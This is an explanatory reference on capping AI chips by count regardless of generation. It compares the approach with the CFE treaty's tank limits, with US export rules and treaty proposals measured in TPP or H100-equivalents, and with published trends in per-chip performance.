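# Capping the Number of AI Chips While Each Chip Keeps Improving

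## What does it mean to count every AI chip as one unit?

A cap on AI chips would limit how many specialised AI processors a country or company may hold. The simplest cap counts every chip as one unit. Under a cap of one million chips, an A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, would count the same as a Rubin GPU from Nvidia's newest generation, although the Rubin can perform about thirteen times as many operations per second. A holder could comply with a million A100s or a million Rubins. No treaty caps AI chips, and the figure of one million is only illustrative. However, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990, counted tanks the same way, with each tank as one unit.

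A generation-blind unit cap counts every AI chip as one unit, whichever generation it belongs to. A generation is a family of chips that a maker releases together to replace an earlier family. The right to hold one chip under the cap is a slot. The cap fixes the number of slots but doesn't limit the computing power of the chip in each slot.

### Why limit chips at all?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built or mainly used for training and running AI models. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to render images. Researchers adopted GPUs for training neural networks around 2010 to 2012. Other AI chips, such as Google's TPU, were designed for AI from the start.

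The usual case for governing AI through its hardware comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, but a chip is a physical object, so a seller or a government can keep it from a particular user. Large-scale AI work is also hard to hide, because it often takes thousands of chips in one cluster, inside a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity. A few firms dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the most advanced lithography (the printing of circuits onto silicon). Sales are concentrated too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, attributes over 60% of the computing capacity of all AI chips to Nvidia's products and much of the remainder to Google's and Amazon's.

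Sastry and colleagues add that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. A unit cap counts chips instead, and one can't tell how much computing power a million chips provide without knowing which chips they are. The same paper lists hardware progress among the problems that any control on computing faces, and it recommends that governments periodically revisit which technologies they control.

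Counting AI chips requires a definition of an AI chip. Sastry and colleagues use the term for high-end, data-centre-grade chips aimed at AI. *Article II* from If Anyone Builds It, the definitions article of a draft treaty to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence, has a broader definition that may include hardware not designed for AI but that users can effectively repurpose for it. According to a note in the draft, an annex would have to define the term more precisely. A definition must also specify whether to count packages or the dies inside them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, each Rubin GPU has two dies, which work and are sold as a single unit. It would count as one chip under a cap on packages and two under a cap on dies.

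### How to measure what a chip can do

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of them a chip can do each second. Modern chips reach trillions (TFLOP/s) or thousands of trillions (PFLOP/s). A chip's speed is hard to interpret without knowing the number format, because a chip works faster on numbers stored in 8 bits than on numbers stored in 16, since each operation takes less work.

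Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure in US export rules, corrects for this by multiplying speed by bit length. The draft treaty gives the formula as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the multiply input

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do each second, in trillions. The 2 is there because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The draft allows only "non-sparse" speeds, which excludes the higher figures that makers quote for calculations where the chip can skip over zeros.

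The draft also defines a unit for comparing different chips. One H100-equivalent is 990 TFLOP/s at 16-bit precision, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. That is 495 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second, so the H100's TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840.

US officials already use sums of this kind. The Commerce Department rewrote its control on advanced chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, October 2023). The current regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduces them, require exporters of controlled AI chips to state each item's total aggregated TPP on the licence application.

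Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 147,645 A100s in the first quarter of 2022, with a combined capacity of 46,554 H100-equivalents, or about 0.32 per chip. The sales figure is uncertain (Epoch's range runs from about 113,000 to 191,000), but the ratio is the same at both ends of the range. Nvidia lists the speed of one Rubin GPU as 4 PFLOP/s at 16 bits.

| Chip | Slots used | Speed at 16 bits (TFLOP/s) | TPP at 16 bits | H100-equivalents |
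|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1 | about 312 | about 5,000 | 0.32 |
| H100 | 1 | 990 | 15,840 | 1 |
| Rubin GPU | 1 | 4,000 | 64,000 | 4.0 |

A million A100s therefore amount to some 315,000 H100-equivalents, and a million Rubins to about 4 million. These figures are based on peak speeds from specifications. A chip's performance in use also depends on its memory and its links to other chips, which TPP doesn't measure. The gap between the two chips also depends on the number format. Nvidia lists the Rubin at 17.5 PFLOP/s at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 140,000, or nearly 9 H100-equivalents per chip instead of about 4.

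Age explains only part of the difference in capacity between chips. Epoch's table for the first quarter of 2024 lists AMD's MI300X at about 1.3 H100-equivalents per chip and Nvidia's H20 at about 0.15. Customers bought both that quarter, and a unit cap would have counted each as one chip, even though the MI300X had almost nine times the capacity of the H20.

### The CFE counting rule

Every arms limit needs a unit of account, which the parties add up to check compliance, and a counting rule that determines which objects they include and how much each one counts. The US government's analysis of the CFE, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*, describes counting rules as the parties' binding recognition that they will count specified items in a certain way, and says that both implementing and verifying an agreement depend on them.

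The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (official British print, UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1993) divided its 22 parties into two groups, the NATO states and the Warsaw Pact states, and set the same ceilings for each group between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each group could keep up to 20,000 battle tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 2,000 attack helicopters and 6,800 combat aircraft. They had 40 months after the treaty entered into force to reach those limits. Every item that met one of the treaty's definitions counted toward the ceilings, apart from a short list of exceptions such as museum pieces, items still being manufactured and items used only for research and development.

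The treaty defines a battle tank as a tracked armoured fighting vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and carries a gun of at least 75 millimetres calibre that can turn through 360 degrees. Wheeled vehicles that entered service later and met the other criteria were also to count. The definition first describes firepower, mobility and protection in general terms, but the figures are what an inspector could check. These figures are minimums, so a vehicle that far exceeded them counted the same as one that barely met them. Unladen weight excluded removable reactive armour, the explosive blocks that crews bolt on against anti-tank weapons, so adding it did not change a tank's weight under the treaty.

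The treaty's list of types, the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment*, shows how much variety fitted under that definition. Its tanks include the Second World War-era Soviet T-34, the T-54 and T-55 that followed it, and the American M-1. The list also covers "all models and versions" of each type, including the M1A1, the improved M-1 that US forces were using when the treaty was signed. A T-55 and an M1A1 each counted as one tank towards the limit of 20,000. The parties had to exchange a tank's type, national name, gun calibre and unladen weight, together with photographs, but did not have to share data on its armour, sights or fire control. For combat aircraft the name was enough, and the list included both the MiG-15 of the Korean War and the MiG-31.

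The ceilings also applied to equipment the parties developed later, according to the State Department's report to the Senate, which accompanied the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991). A party had to notify the others when a new model entered service. It could then replace an old model with the new one without changing its total.

The negotiators did set some limits within categories. Each group could have no more than 16,500 of its 20,000 tanks in active units, with the rest in designated storage. No more than 18,000 of its 30,000 armoured combat vehicles could be infantry fighting vehicles or heavily armed vehicles, so the rest had to be lightly armed troop carriers. This second limit roughly accounts for quality without scoring any vehicle. None of the five categories had a limit based on age or generation.

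### Why negotiators accept such a rule

One reason to count equipment is that it is easier to see than most of what makes an army strong. NATO and the Warsaw Pact spent about 15 years, until February 1989, negotiating limits on manpower, and the State Department concluded that those talks produced no workable and verifiable limits. The CFE negotiators turned to equipment and finished in about 20 months. The politics of Eastern Europe changed enormously in those months, so the choice of unit doesn't fully explain their success, but it did make checking practical. Simonet (2025), in *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*, counts more than 5,500 on-site inspections and more than 72,000 pieces of equipment eliminated in the treaty's first 20 years. The treaty has since collapsed. Russia's withdrawal took effect in November 2023, and NATO announced a suspension the same day. Graef, in *The end of the Treaty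 on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, attributes the collapse mainly to the failure to agree on Russia's place in European security.

This argument applies only partly to chips. CFE inspectors had no automatic right to look inside small containers or buildings with doors less than two metres wide. That limit matters little for tanks, which are too large to hide in such places, but an accelerator fits in a small box. Outsiders can detect the data centre around a large cluster, but they would need access, records or both to count the chips inside exactly.

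Counting items is also attractive because nobody has to agree on their quality. Lippert (2024), in *Military Balancing for Future Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, observes that most conventional arms agreements set plain numerical limits, and that the CFE treaty made no distinction between a tank built in 1955 and one built in 1990. He acknowledges that an M1A1 with thermal sights, better targeting and thicker armour counted the same as a T-72 without them, although those differences were decisive in the Gulf War of 1991. But a plain count is quick and requires few subjective judgements, whereas there is no single accepted way to weight military forces. Sorting weapons by generation does not solve this problem, because they improve continuously and any dividing line is open to dispute. Lippert still proposes a weighted system, in which an infantry soldier is one point, and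 lists "substantial subjectivity in the scoring" as its disadvantage.

This second argument is much weaker for chips. Nobody has a formula for what a thermal sight adds to a tank, but chips have one in TPP, and exporters already report the result on a government form. TPP is imperfect, as the Rubin's two values show, and states could argue over the number format or its omission of memory. Those disputes would be narrower than one over the worth of a T-72. A negotiator who counted all chips as equal would be giving up a usable measure of quality, whereas the CFE's negotiators had none that both sides accepted.

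If every chip counts as one unit, an owner can increase computing capacity without increasing the chip count. Suppose an owner has 1,000 slots, all filled with A100s, for a total of about 315 H100-equivalents. To add a Rubin, the owner must give up a chip, and the obvious choice is an A100, since the swap loses 0.32 of an H100-equivalent and gains 4. After 100 such swaps, the owner still has 1,000 chips, but their capacity has more than doubled to about 690 H100-equivalents. The Rubins make up a tenth of the chips and supply nearly three-fifths of the capacity.

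If owners behave as this arithmetic suggests, three effects follow. Owners retire working chips early, because each one takes up a place under the cap that a better chip could fill. Computing power becomes concentrated in the newest chips. The number of chips also gradually stops indicating how much computing power exists, which is what the agreement was meant to limit. A cap on tanks could in principle have the same three effects, so theDIFFERENCE lies in how quickly they happen. That depends on how fast each new generation improves on the last and how soon owners would have replaced their chips anyway.

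## Do any existing limits or proposals count chips this way?

No government has adopted a permanent generation-blind unit cap, and none of the proposals described below calls for one. US officials have counted chips, or considered doing so, but usually only chips of a particular model. When a rule had to cover many models, they counted TPP instead. The closest thing to a generation-blind count is a reported agreement to sell chips to the United Arab Emirates.

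The official limits are all American. Most also differ from the CFE because they restrict what US firms may export, while the CFE limited what its parties held. Export limits don't count chips that the buyer already owns or gets from a Chinese maker such as Huawei. Scrapping an old chip would free up allowance for the holder of a slot, but it doesn't for a buyer under an export limit.

### Limits on sales of the H200

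The H200, a late model from Nvidia's Hopper generation, matches the H100's speed but has more and faster memory. Until January 2026, the US government by default refused licences to export such chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review for sales to users in China and Macau. The bureau (BIS) runs export controls within the Commerce Department.

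To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. According to its summary, the chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The exporter must also show that its sales to China will not exceed half of its US sales.

Half of what, exactly? The rule's introduction speaks of half of the "total product shipped" to US customers, which suggests a count of chips. The operative text, which is what binds exporters, uses TPP: the aggregate TPP exported to China or Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the aggregate TPP shipped for use in the United States, for the same product, since its launch. So the legal unit is TPP. For a single model, though, the choice makes no difference. If each chip has a TPP of p, and exporters have shipped n(US) chips to US customers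 and n(China) to China, the condition is

n(China) × p ≤ 0.5 × n(US) × p

and p cancels, which leaves n(China) ≤ 0.5 × n(US). The two units would give different answers only if chips sold as one model differed in TPP, or if an exporter pooled several models. The rule requires exporters to explain any change in a model's specifications since launch, and it compares exports with US shipments of the same product, so neither case should arise often.

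Outside analysts read the limit as a count for each model. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026) describes it as half the number of same-model chips sold in the United States. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s by the end of 2025 and assumes that 85 percent went to US customers. That makes 1.7 million US sales, so the limit for H200s would be 850,000. The MI325X adds the equivalent of roughly 40,000 more, for a total of about 890,000 H200-equivalents. Both inputs are uncertain because CNAS inferred the number of H200s from sales of all Hopper chips, and the US share from a survey of AI supercomputers.

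The limit can rise as US customers buy more of the same model. IAPS expects it to grow at first by about 150,000 chips a quarter, then level off as those customers move to newer chips. CNAS expects little growth because US purchases of the H200 had already mostly levelled off. Either way, the limit stops growing when US customers stop buying the H200, even though they keep buying newer, faster chips.

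In early 2026, US officials also considered letting each Chinese company buy no more than 75,000 H200s, according to The Business Times' *US mulls capping Nvidia H200 sales at 75,000 per Chinese customer*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. Alibaba and ByteDance had each privately told Nvidia they wanted more than twice that many. The 75,000 chips would have been enough for a midsize data centre of about 100 megawatts. Trump's team had earlier set an upper limit of one million chips for China as a whole, and some officials thought the number of chips was the most important constraint.

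Shipments of AMD's MI325 would have counted toward the same 75,000. Like the CFE's rule for tanks, the proposal would have counted each chip as one even though the two models differ in speed. AMD lists the MI325X at about 1,307 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, against 990 for the H200. Under the cap, a company could therefore have received about 99,000 H100-equivalents by buying only AMD chips, compared with 75,000 by buying only H200s. That gap of a third is small compared with the gap between chip generations, and the Rubin was not on offer.

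### The reported agreement with the UAE

Reuters reported in May 2025, also from unnamed sources, that the United States had reached a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips a year. The number is a count of chips, and "most advanced" does not specify a model. If the phrase meant the best chip on sale each year, the same agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 H100-equivalents in a year when the H100 was the best chip and about 2 million in a year when the Rubin was.

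This would still not be the kind of generation-blind cap this reference examines. The figure covers a year's imports, so the UAE's total holdings could rise every year. The agreement was also preliminary, and a final text could define the chips more tightly. US licensing still applies too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary of the export rule BIS issued in November 2026, lists a licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE, with an exception for certain preapproved entities.

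### Limits in TPP

The most ambitious attempt to ration chips by country was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, days before leaving office. It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives the main test for a covered chip as a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, which is just low enough to include the A100.

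*US swings boldly to block China's AI progress*, by Hmaidi and Chang, describes the scheme as dividing the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners could buy chips freely, while China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could not buy any. The middle tier of about 120 countries had quotas, and a country could raise its quota by adopting equivalent export controls and guarding against diversion to China.

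The rule set the basic quota at 790 million TPP for each country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A country could have used the same quota for about 158,000 A100s or 5,600 Rubins (at the Rubin's 8-bit TPP), so switching to newer chips would not have given it more computing power.

The quotas never operated, so nobody learned how well this approach would work. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

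The November rule has its own TPP threshold, aimed at a different problem, which is that Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries without importing any. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in a press statement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that it aimed to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI.) According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold applies to a single site or to a group of linked sites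 that share work.

*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that TechCrunch converted the threshold to about 750 H100s or H200s. The threshold is about 330 chips for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip with a TPP of about 36,000, and about 86 for the Rubin. A data centre that served Chinese customers with 750 H100s would be just under the threshold. If it replaced them one for one with Rubins, it would be at almost nine times the threshold.

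The threshold triggers a licence application, which BIS reviews case by case, so it doesn't cap how many chips the data centre may own. A site with 100,000 chips could stay below it by providing only a few hundred of them to the customers in question. Systems that recommend products or posts for online retailers and social media companies are exempt.

The US government issued the rule unilaterally. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that the administration did so just as President Trump was leaving to meet President Xi in Shenzhen. The US-China talks of autumn 2026 produced no agreed limit on chips.

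### Proposals for international limits

Proposals for an international agreement on AI mostly set limits in units of performance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s draft treaty, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, sets its threshold at 16 H100-equivalents. Any larger cluster would have to be in a facility declared by its government and open to monitoring by inspectors. About 50 A100s would reach that threshold, but four Rubins would exceed it.

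In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI suggest a similar limit, expressed in chips. They would make it illegal to exceed a low threshold, for example the level of eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024, without international monitoring. Although this threshold is stated as a number of chips, specifying 2024 GPUs fixes the level of performance, so someone with eight chips from a much later generation would be over it.

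Other proposals use units of computation rather than numbers of chips. *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025) proposes limiting the speed at which an AI system may run to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and also limiting the total computation used to train it. About 100,000 H100s or 25,000 Rubins could reach that speed at 16 bits. *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and others, 2024) would require a licence for data centres above a threshold in FLOP/s.

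None of these thresholds limits the total number of chips in a country. MIRI's draft and Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion limit how much hardware a person may hold unmonitored, and Aguirre's limit applies to an AI system. A country could comply with MIRI's threshold and still have millions of chips if they were in monitored facilities and the treaty's other articles allowed their use.

| Rule or proposal | Date | Unit | Number | Status |
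|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cap on sales to each Chinese customer | Early 2026 | Chips (H200 and MI325) | 75,000 | Under discussion when reported |
| US bound on sales to China | Early 2026 | Chips (H200) | 1 million | Set by officials, according to unnamed sources |
| US-UAE agreement | May 2025 | Chips (Nvidia's "most advanced") | 500,000 a year | Preliminary, according to unnamed sources |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | Chips (top GPUs of 2024) | 8 without monitoring | Proposal |
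| US rule on H200-class chips | January 2026 | TPP of the same model | 50% of US shipments | Took effect 15 January 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | TPP | 790 million per country | Never enforced, rescinded November 2026 |
| US rule on remote access | November 2026 | TPP | 12 million per data centre or linked group | Took effect 19 November 2026 |
| MIRI draft treaty | 2025 | H100-equivalents | 16 per unmonitored cluster | Proposal |
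| Aguirre | 2025 | FLOP/s | 10²⁰ per running AI system | Proposal |

### How naming a model or a year fixes the generation

A limit on chips of a named model is also a limit on computing power. If a company may buy 75,000 H200s, it can get at most 75,000 times the computing power of one H200, and that maximum will be the same in 2030 as in 2026. If the rule didn't name a model, the company could fill the same allowance with the best chip available at the time. With Rubins, it would have about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The 75,000 limit is therefore not a precedent for a cap that counts chips regardless of generation, because it applies only to H200s.

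The proposed US cap specified by model name which chips a company could buy, so a faster chip would have needed a separate decision. Inspectors would only have had to tell one model from another. MIRI's draft instead uses the H100 as a unit of measurement and converts every other chip into H100 equivalents. This method can cover chips that don't exist yet, but it requires a conversion formula.

A rule can exclude particular chips by setting a performance ceiling instead of naming them. The January 2026 rule excludes any chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, which includes the B200 and the Rubin. BIS requires an independent laboratory in the United States to confirm the TPP and memory bandwidth of each shipment, and the laboratory may do so by testing a sample.

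Naming a year is less precise than naming a chip model. Eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024 could mean eight H200s, which amount to 8 H100-equivalents, or eight B200s, which Nvidia began shipping late that year. At roughly 2,250 TFLOP/s each at 16 bits, eight B200s amount to about 18 H100-equivalents. A treaty would have to specify the chip. This is a small problem compared with having no date, because the ambiguity stays at about a factor of two however long the treaty lasts.

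A limit tied to a fixed chip generation falls behind as chips improve. CNAS points out that if US computing power keeps growing about threefold a year while exports to China stay fixed, the US lead will widen. At that rate, an allowance equal to a tenth of US computing power today would equal about a ninetieth in two years. A government that wants to hold a rival back may welcome this, but the rival and the firms that want to sell to it will ask for a newer model to be added to the list.

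US policy has already moved once toward allowing China to buy more powerful chips. The Business Times reported that the H200 has about six times the computing power of the chips the Trump administration had previously authorised for sale to China. Trump also considered allowing Blackwell chips but decided against it, at least for the time being. IAPS noted in January 2026 that no law prevented the administration from extending the policy to Blackwell and Rubin chips.

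If officials kept the number in such a limit and updated only the chip model it refers to, the limit would turn into a generation-blind cap in stages. For example, the bound of one million chips for China would allow about four times as much computing power if it referred to the Rubin instead of the H200. Unlike with a true generation-blind cap, someone would have to decide on each increase.

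## How fast does the performance of a single chip rise?

Across all kinds of AI chips, peak speed in a fixed number format has doubled about every 2.3 years. In the leading AI supercomputers, speed per chip has doubled about every 1.5 years. By one estimate, Nvidia's GB300, first sold in 2025, has eight times the H200's capacity for running AI agents. These figures differ because they measure different things, and some are more relevant to a unit cap than others.

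### From the A100 to the Rubin

The speeds below are dense, meaning they leave out any gain from skipping zeros. Each chip has two values in H100-equivalents, one for 16-bit and one for 8-bit numbers.

| Chip | Year | 16-bit TFLOP/s | 8-bit TFLOP/s | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) | H100-equivalents (16-bit / 8-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 624 | 80 | 2.0 | 400 | 0.32 / 0.32 |
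| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 1,980 | 80 | 3.35 | 700 | 1 / 1 |
| B200 | 2024 | about 2,250 | about 4,500 | 180 | 8 | 1,000 | 2.3 / 2.3 |
| B300 | 2025 | about 2,250 | about 4,500 | 288 | 8 | 1,100–1,400 | 2.3 / 2.3 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2025 | about 2,300 | 4,614 | 192 | 7.4 | – | 2.3 / 2.3 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 288 | 22 | – | 4.0 / 8.8 |

The memory figures for the H100 and B200 match those in *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a comparison by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The TPU's 8-bit speed and memory come from Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)*, and its 16-bit speed is half the 8-bit speed. The A100's 8-bit speed is for whole numbers because that chip has no 8-bit floating-point format.

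Epoch AI's sales data to the end of 2025 cover every chip in the table except the Rubin. The Rubin's row gives Nvidia's specifications for a chip that customers only began to receive in 2026. Google also has a newer chip than the v7, the TPU 8i. Broadcom, which develops TPUs with Google and supplies them, began production shipments of the 8i in mid-2026, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The 8i has 288 GB of memory, 50% more than the v7, and three times as much on-chip memory, according to StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*.

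Chipmakers often advertise sparse speeds, which are higher than dense ones. Nvidia gives the Rubin "up to 50 petaflops of sparse NVFP4 performance" (NVFP4 is its 4-bit number format) and repeats the figure later in the same article without the word "sparse". Comparing that figure with the B200's dense 4-bit speed of 9 petaflops would make the Rubin seem 5.6 times as fast. If the Rubin's dense speed doubles from 8 bits to 4, as the B200's does, its dense 4-bit speed is 35 petaflops, about 3.9 times the B200's.

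At 16 bits, the gain from one generation to the next has been shrinking. The H100 was 3.2 times as fast as the A100, the B200 was 2.3 times as fast as the H100, and the Rubin is 1.8 times as fast as the B200. The gain has not shrunk at 8 bits, where the Rubin is 3.9 times as fast as the B200. Nvidia has focused on the shorter formats that AI developers increasingly use. The B300, likewise, is no faster than the B200 at 16 or 8 bits, but it is faster at 4 bits and has 60 percent more memory.

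Over the six years from the A100 to the Rubin, speed rose 12.8-fold at 16 bits and 28-fold at 8 bits, or 1.53-fold and 1.74-fold a year. These rates come from only two chips by one maker, so a different choice of chips or years would change them noticeably.

Part of the gain comes from making each chip bigger. The B200 is 7.2 times as fast as the A100 at 16 bits but draws 2.5 times the power, so its speed per watt is only 2.9 times as high. It also has two large dies where the A100 has one, yet a cap on packages would still count it as one chip. Speed per watt matters to data-centre owners who pay for electricity, but an owner who is short of slots cares more about speed per chip, which has risen much faster.

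### Why the published growth rates differ

The claim that chip performance doubles every few years comes mainly from Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. He looked at the 16-bit speed of machine-learning chips of many makers and found growth of 36 percent a year, with a similar trend at 32 bits. He attributes the growth to rising transistor counts, other improvements in manufacturing, and designs specialised for AI. An annual growth factor g converts into a doubling time d as

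d = ln 2 / ln g

and with g = 1.36 this gives about 2.3 years.

Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found faster growth among the chips in the ten fastest AI supercomputers at each point in time. The 16-bit speed of those systems grew 2.5-fold a year, roughly half from more chips and half from better ones. Speed per chip rose 1.6-fold a year (90 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 1.7), doubling every 1.5 years. For AI chips in general, they cite growth of 1.38-fold a year at 16 bits, close to Rahman's figure, and 1.28-fold at 32 bits.

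They attribute the difference to leading supercomputers mostly using leading chips. A trend across all AI chips also includes the cheaper and smaller models that makers release alongside their best ones. Under a unit cap, owners would have good reason to avoid the smaller models, so the supercomputer figure is probably a better guide to what they would install. However, it covers a short period with few chip generations. Nvidia's V100 accounted for more than 90 percent of the installed performance between 2019 and 2021, so the trend depends heavily on the jumps from the V100 to the A100 and from the A100 to the H100.

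Both estimates fix the number format, so they leave out what developers gain by switching to a shorter one. Epoch AI notes that developers have been moving to lower-precision formats, using hardware optimised for them. A developer who moved a model from 16 bits on an A100 to 8 bits on an H100 would have gained a factor of 6.3 in peak speed, compared with 3.2 for staying at 16 bits. The extra speed is useful as long as the model still works well with less precise numbers. TPP would rise only by a factor of 3.2, because the halved bit length cancels the doubled speed.

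Growth in performance per dollar is a third figure in common use. Epoch AI estimates it for each quarter as

performance per dollar = Σ (TPP × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

where the sums run over 24 types of chip. From the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025 it grew by 49 percent a year after inflation, which means it doubled every 1.7 years. The confidence interval is wide, from 36 to 66 percent, and growth was very uneven. Performance per dollar rose at only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

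Performance per dollar is the wrong measure for a unit cap, because a cap on the number of chips doesn't limit what each chip may cost. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 of 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, so performance per dollar rose only 37-fold. Google's TPU v6e offers almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100 in the same data, partly because Epoch prices it at what Google pays its suppliers. But Epoch's sales table puts one v6e at only about 0.93 H100-equivalents, so it is a poor choice for a buyer limited by the number of chips.

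| What grows | Data | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, AI chips of all kinds | Rahman, published 2024 | 1.36-fold | 2.3 years |
| 16-bit speed per chip, leading AI supercomputers | Pilz and colleagues, published 2025 | 1.6-fold | 1.5 years |
| TPP per dollar, chips sold | Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years |
| 16-bit speed, A100 to Rubin | Calculated from specifications, 2020–2026 | 1.53-fold | 1.6 years |
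| 8-bit speed, A100 to Rubin | Calculated from specifications, 2020–2026 | 1.74-fold | 1.2 years |

### Google's TPU shipments in 2026

Total computing power can grow faster than the number of chips, even over a few months. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Somala and You (2026) estimate that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in its fiscal quarter ending in early August 2026, about 65 percent more than in the previous quarter. They estimate that the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled over the same period, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

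Dividing one by the other separates the two sources of growth. In the earlier quarter Broadcom shipped about 485,000 chips with 1 million H100-equivalents, or 2.1 per chip. In the later quarter the average was 2.5. So

2.0 (computing power) ≈ 1.65 (chips) × 1.21 (power per chip)

and the average TPU became about a fifth more powerful in three months. Someone who tracked only the number of chips would have seen growth of 65 percent when computing power grew by 100 percent.

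Somala and You attribute that quarter's rise of a fifth in average performance per TPU to a shift towards more powerful models. It would be a mistake to project the same rise for every quarter, because performance per chip in a fleet tends to rise quickly while a new model replaces an old one and slowly in between. The average of 2.5 H100-equivalents is slightly more than the 2.3 of a TPU v7. The first TPU 8i shipments could explain the difference, but so could the rounding of both totals.

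The estimate has a weakness for this purpose because Broadcom doesn't publish how many TPUs it ships. Epoch AI infers the number from a model of production costs and an estimate of Broadcom's profit margin. If Epoch has the mix of TPU models wrong, its figures for the number of chips and the power per chip will be off in opposite directions. Inspectors enforcing a unit cap would have an exact count but no information about power.

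Figures for the whole industry also combine the effects of more chips and better chips. One example is the estimate by Juniewicz and You (2026) in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

### What peak speed leaves out

All the rates so far describe how fast a chip can calculate when it always has data to work on. In practice, a chip often waits for data to arrive from memory, and the length of the wait depends on the task.

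Training a model consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are big tables of numbers. The chip uses each number many times after fetching it, so calculation speed is usually the limit. Running a finished model (inference) involves more multiplication of a matrix by a single column of numbers, so the chip does little calculation with each number in the matrix before it must fetch the next. Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2025) describe this shift in *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* and say that generative AI models rely on high memory bandwidth to compensate. For the same reason, Epoch AI warns that its H100-equivalents, which it bases on peak 8-bit speed, are most accurate for training.

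AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, depend even more on memory. At each step the model draws on everything it has read and done so far, and the chip stores results for all that text to avoid recomputing them. A chip with more memory can hold these results for more users at once, and one with more bandwidth can read them faster. For example, the H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but can serve more agents, because it has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth instead of 3.35 TB/s.

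In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index meant to capture this, introduced in Li (2026), *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once, taking into account speed, memory and communication between chips. According to iXBT's Russian-language account, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index assumes a model that has about 262,000 tokens (short pieces of text) already in storage and must process about 1,000 new ones for each request.

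Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses this index to compare all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026. Their combined capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold (90 percent interval 4.2 to 5.1), while their combined peak speed at 8 bits grew 2.6-fold.

Both numbers include the large growth in the number of chips that year, so neither is a growth rate per chip. But that growth affects both totals equally, so it cancels out of the ratio between them. The world's chips could do 1.8 times as much agentic work per unit of peak speed as a year earlier. A cap that weighted chips by FLOP/s would have missed that gain, and a count of chips would have missed both the gain and the rise in speed per chip.

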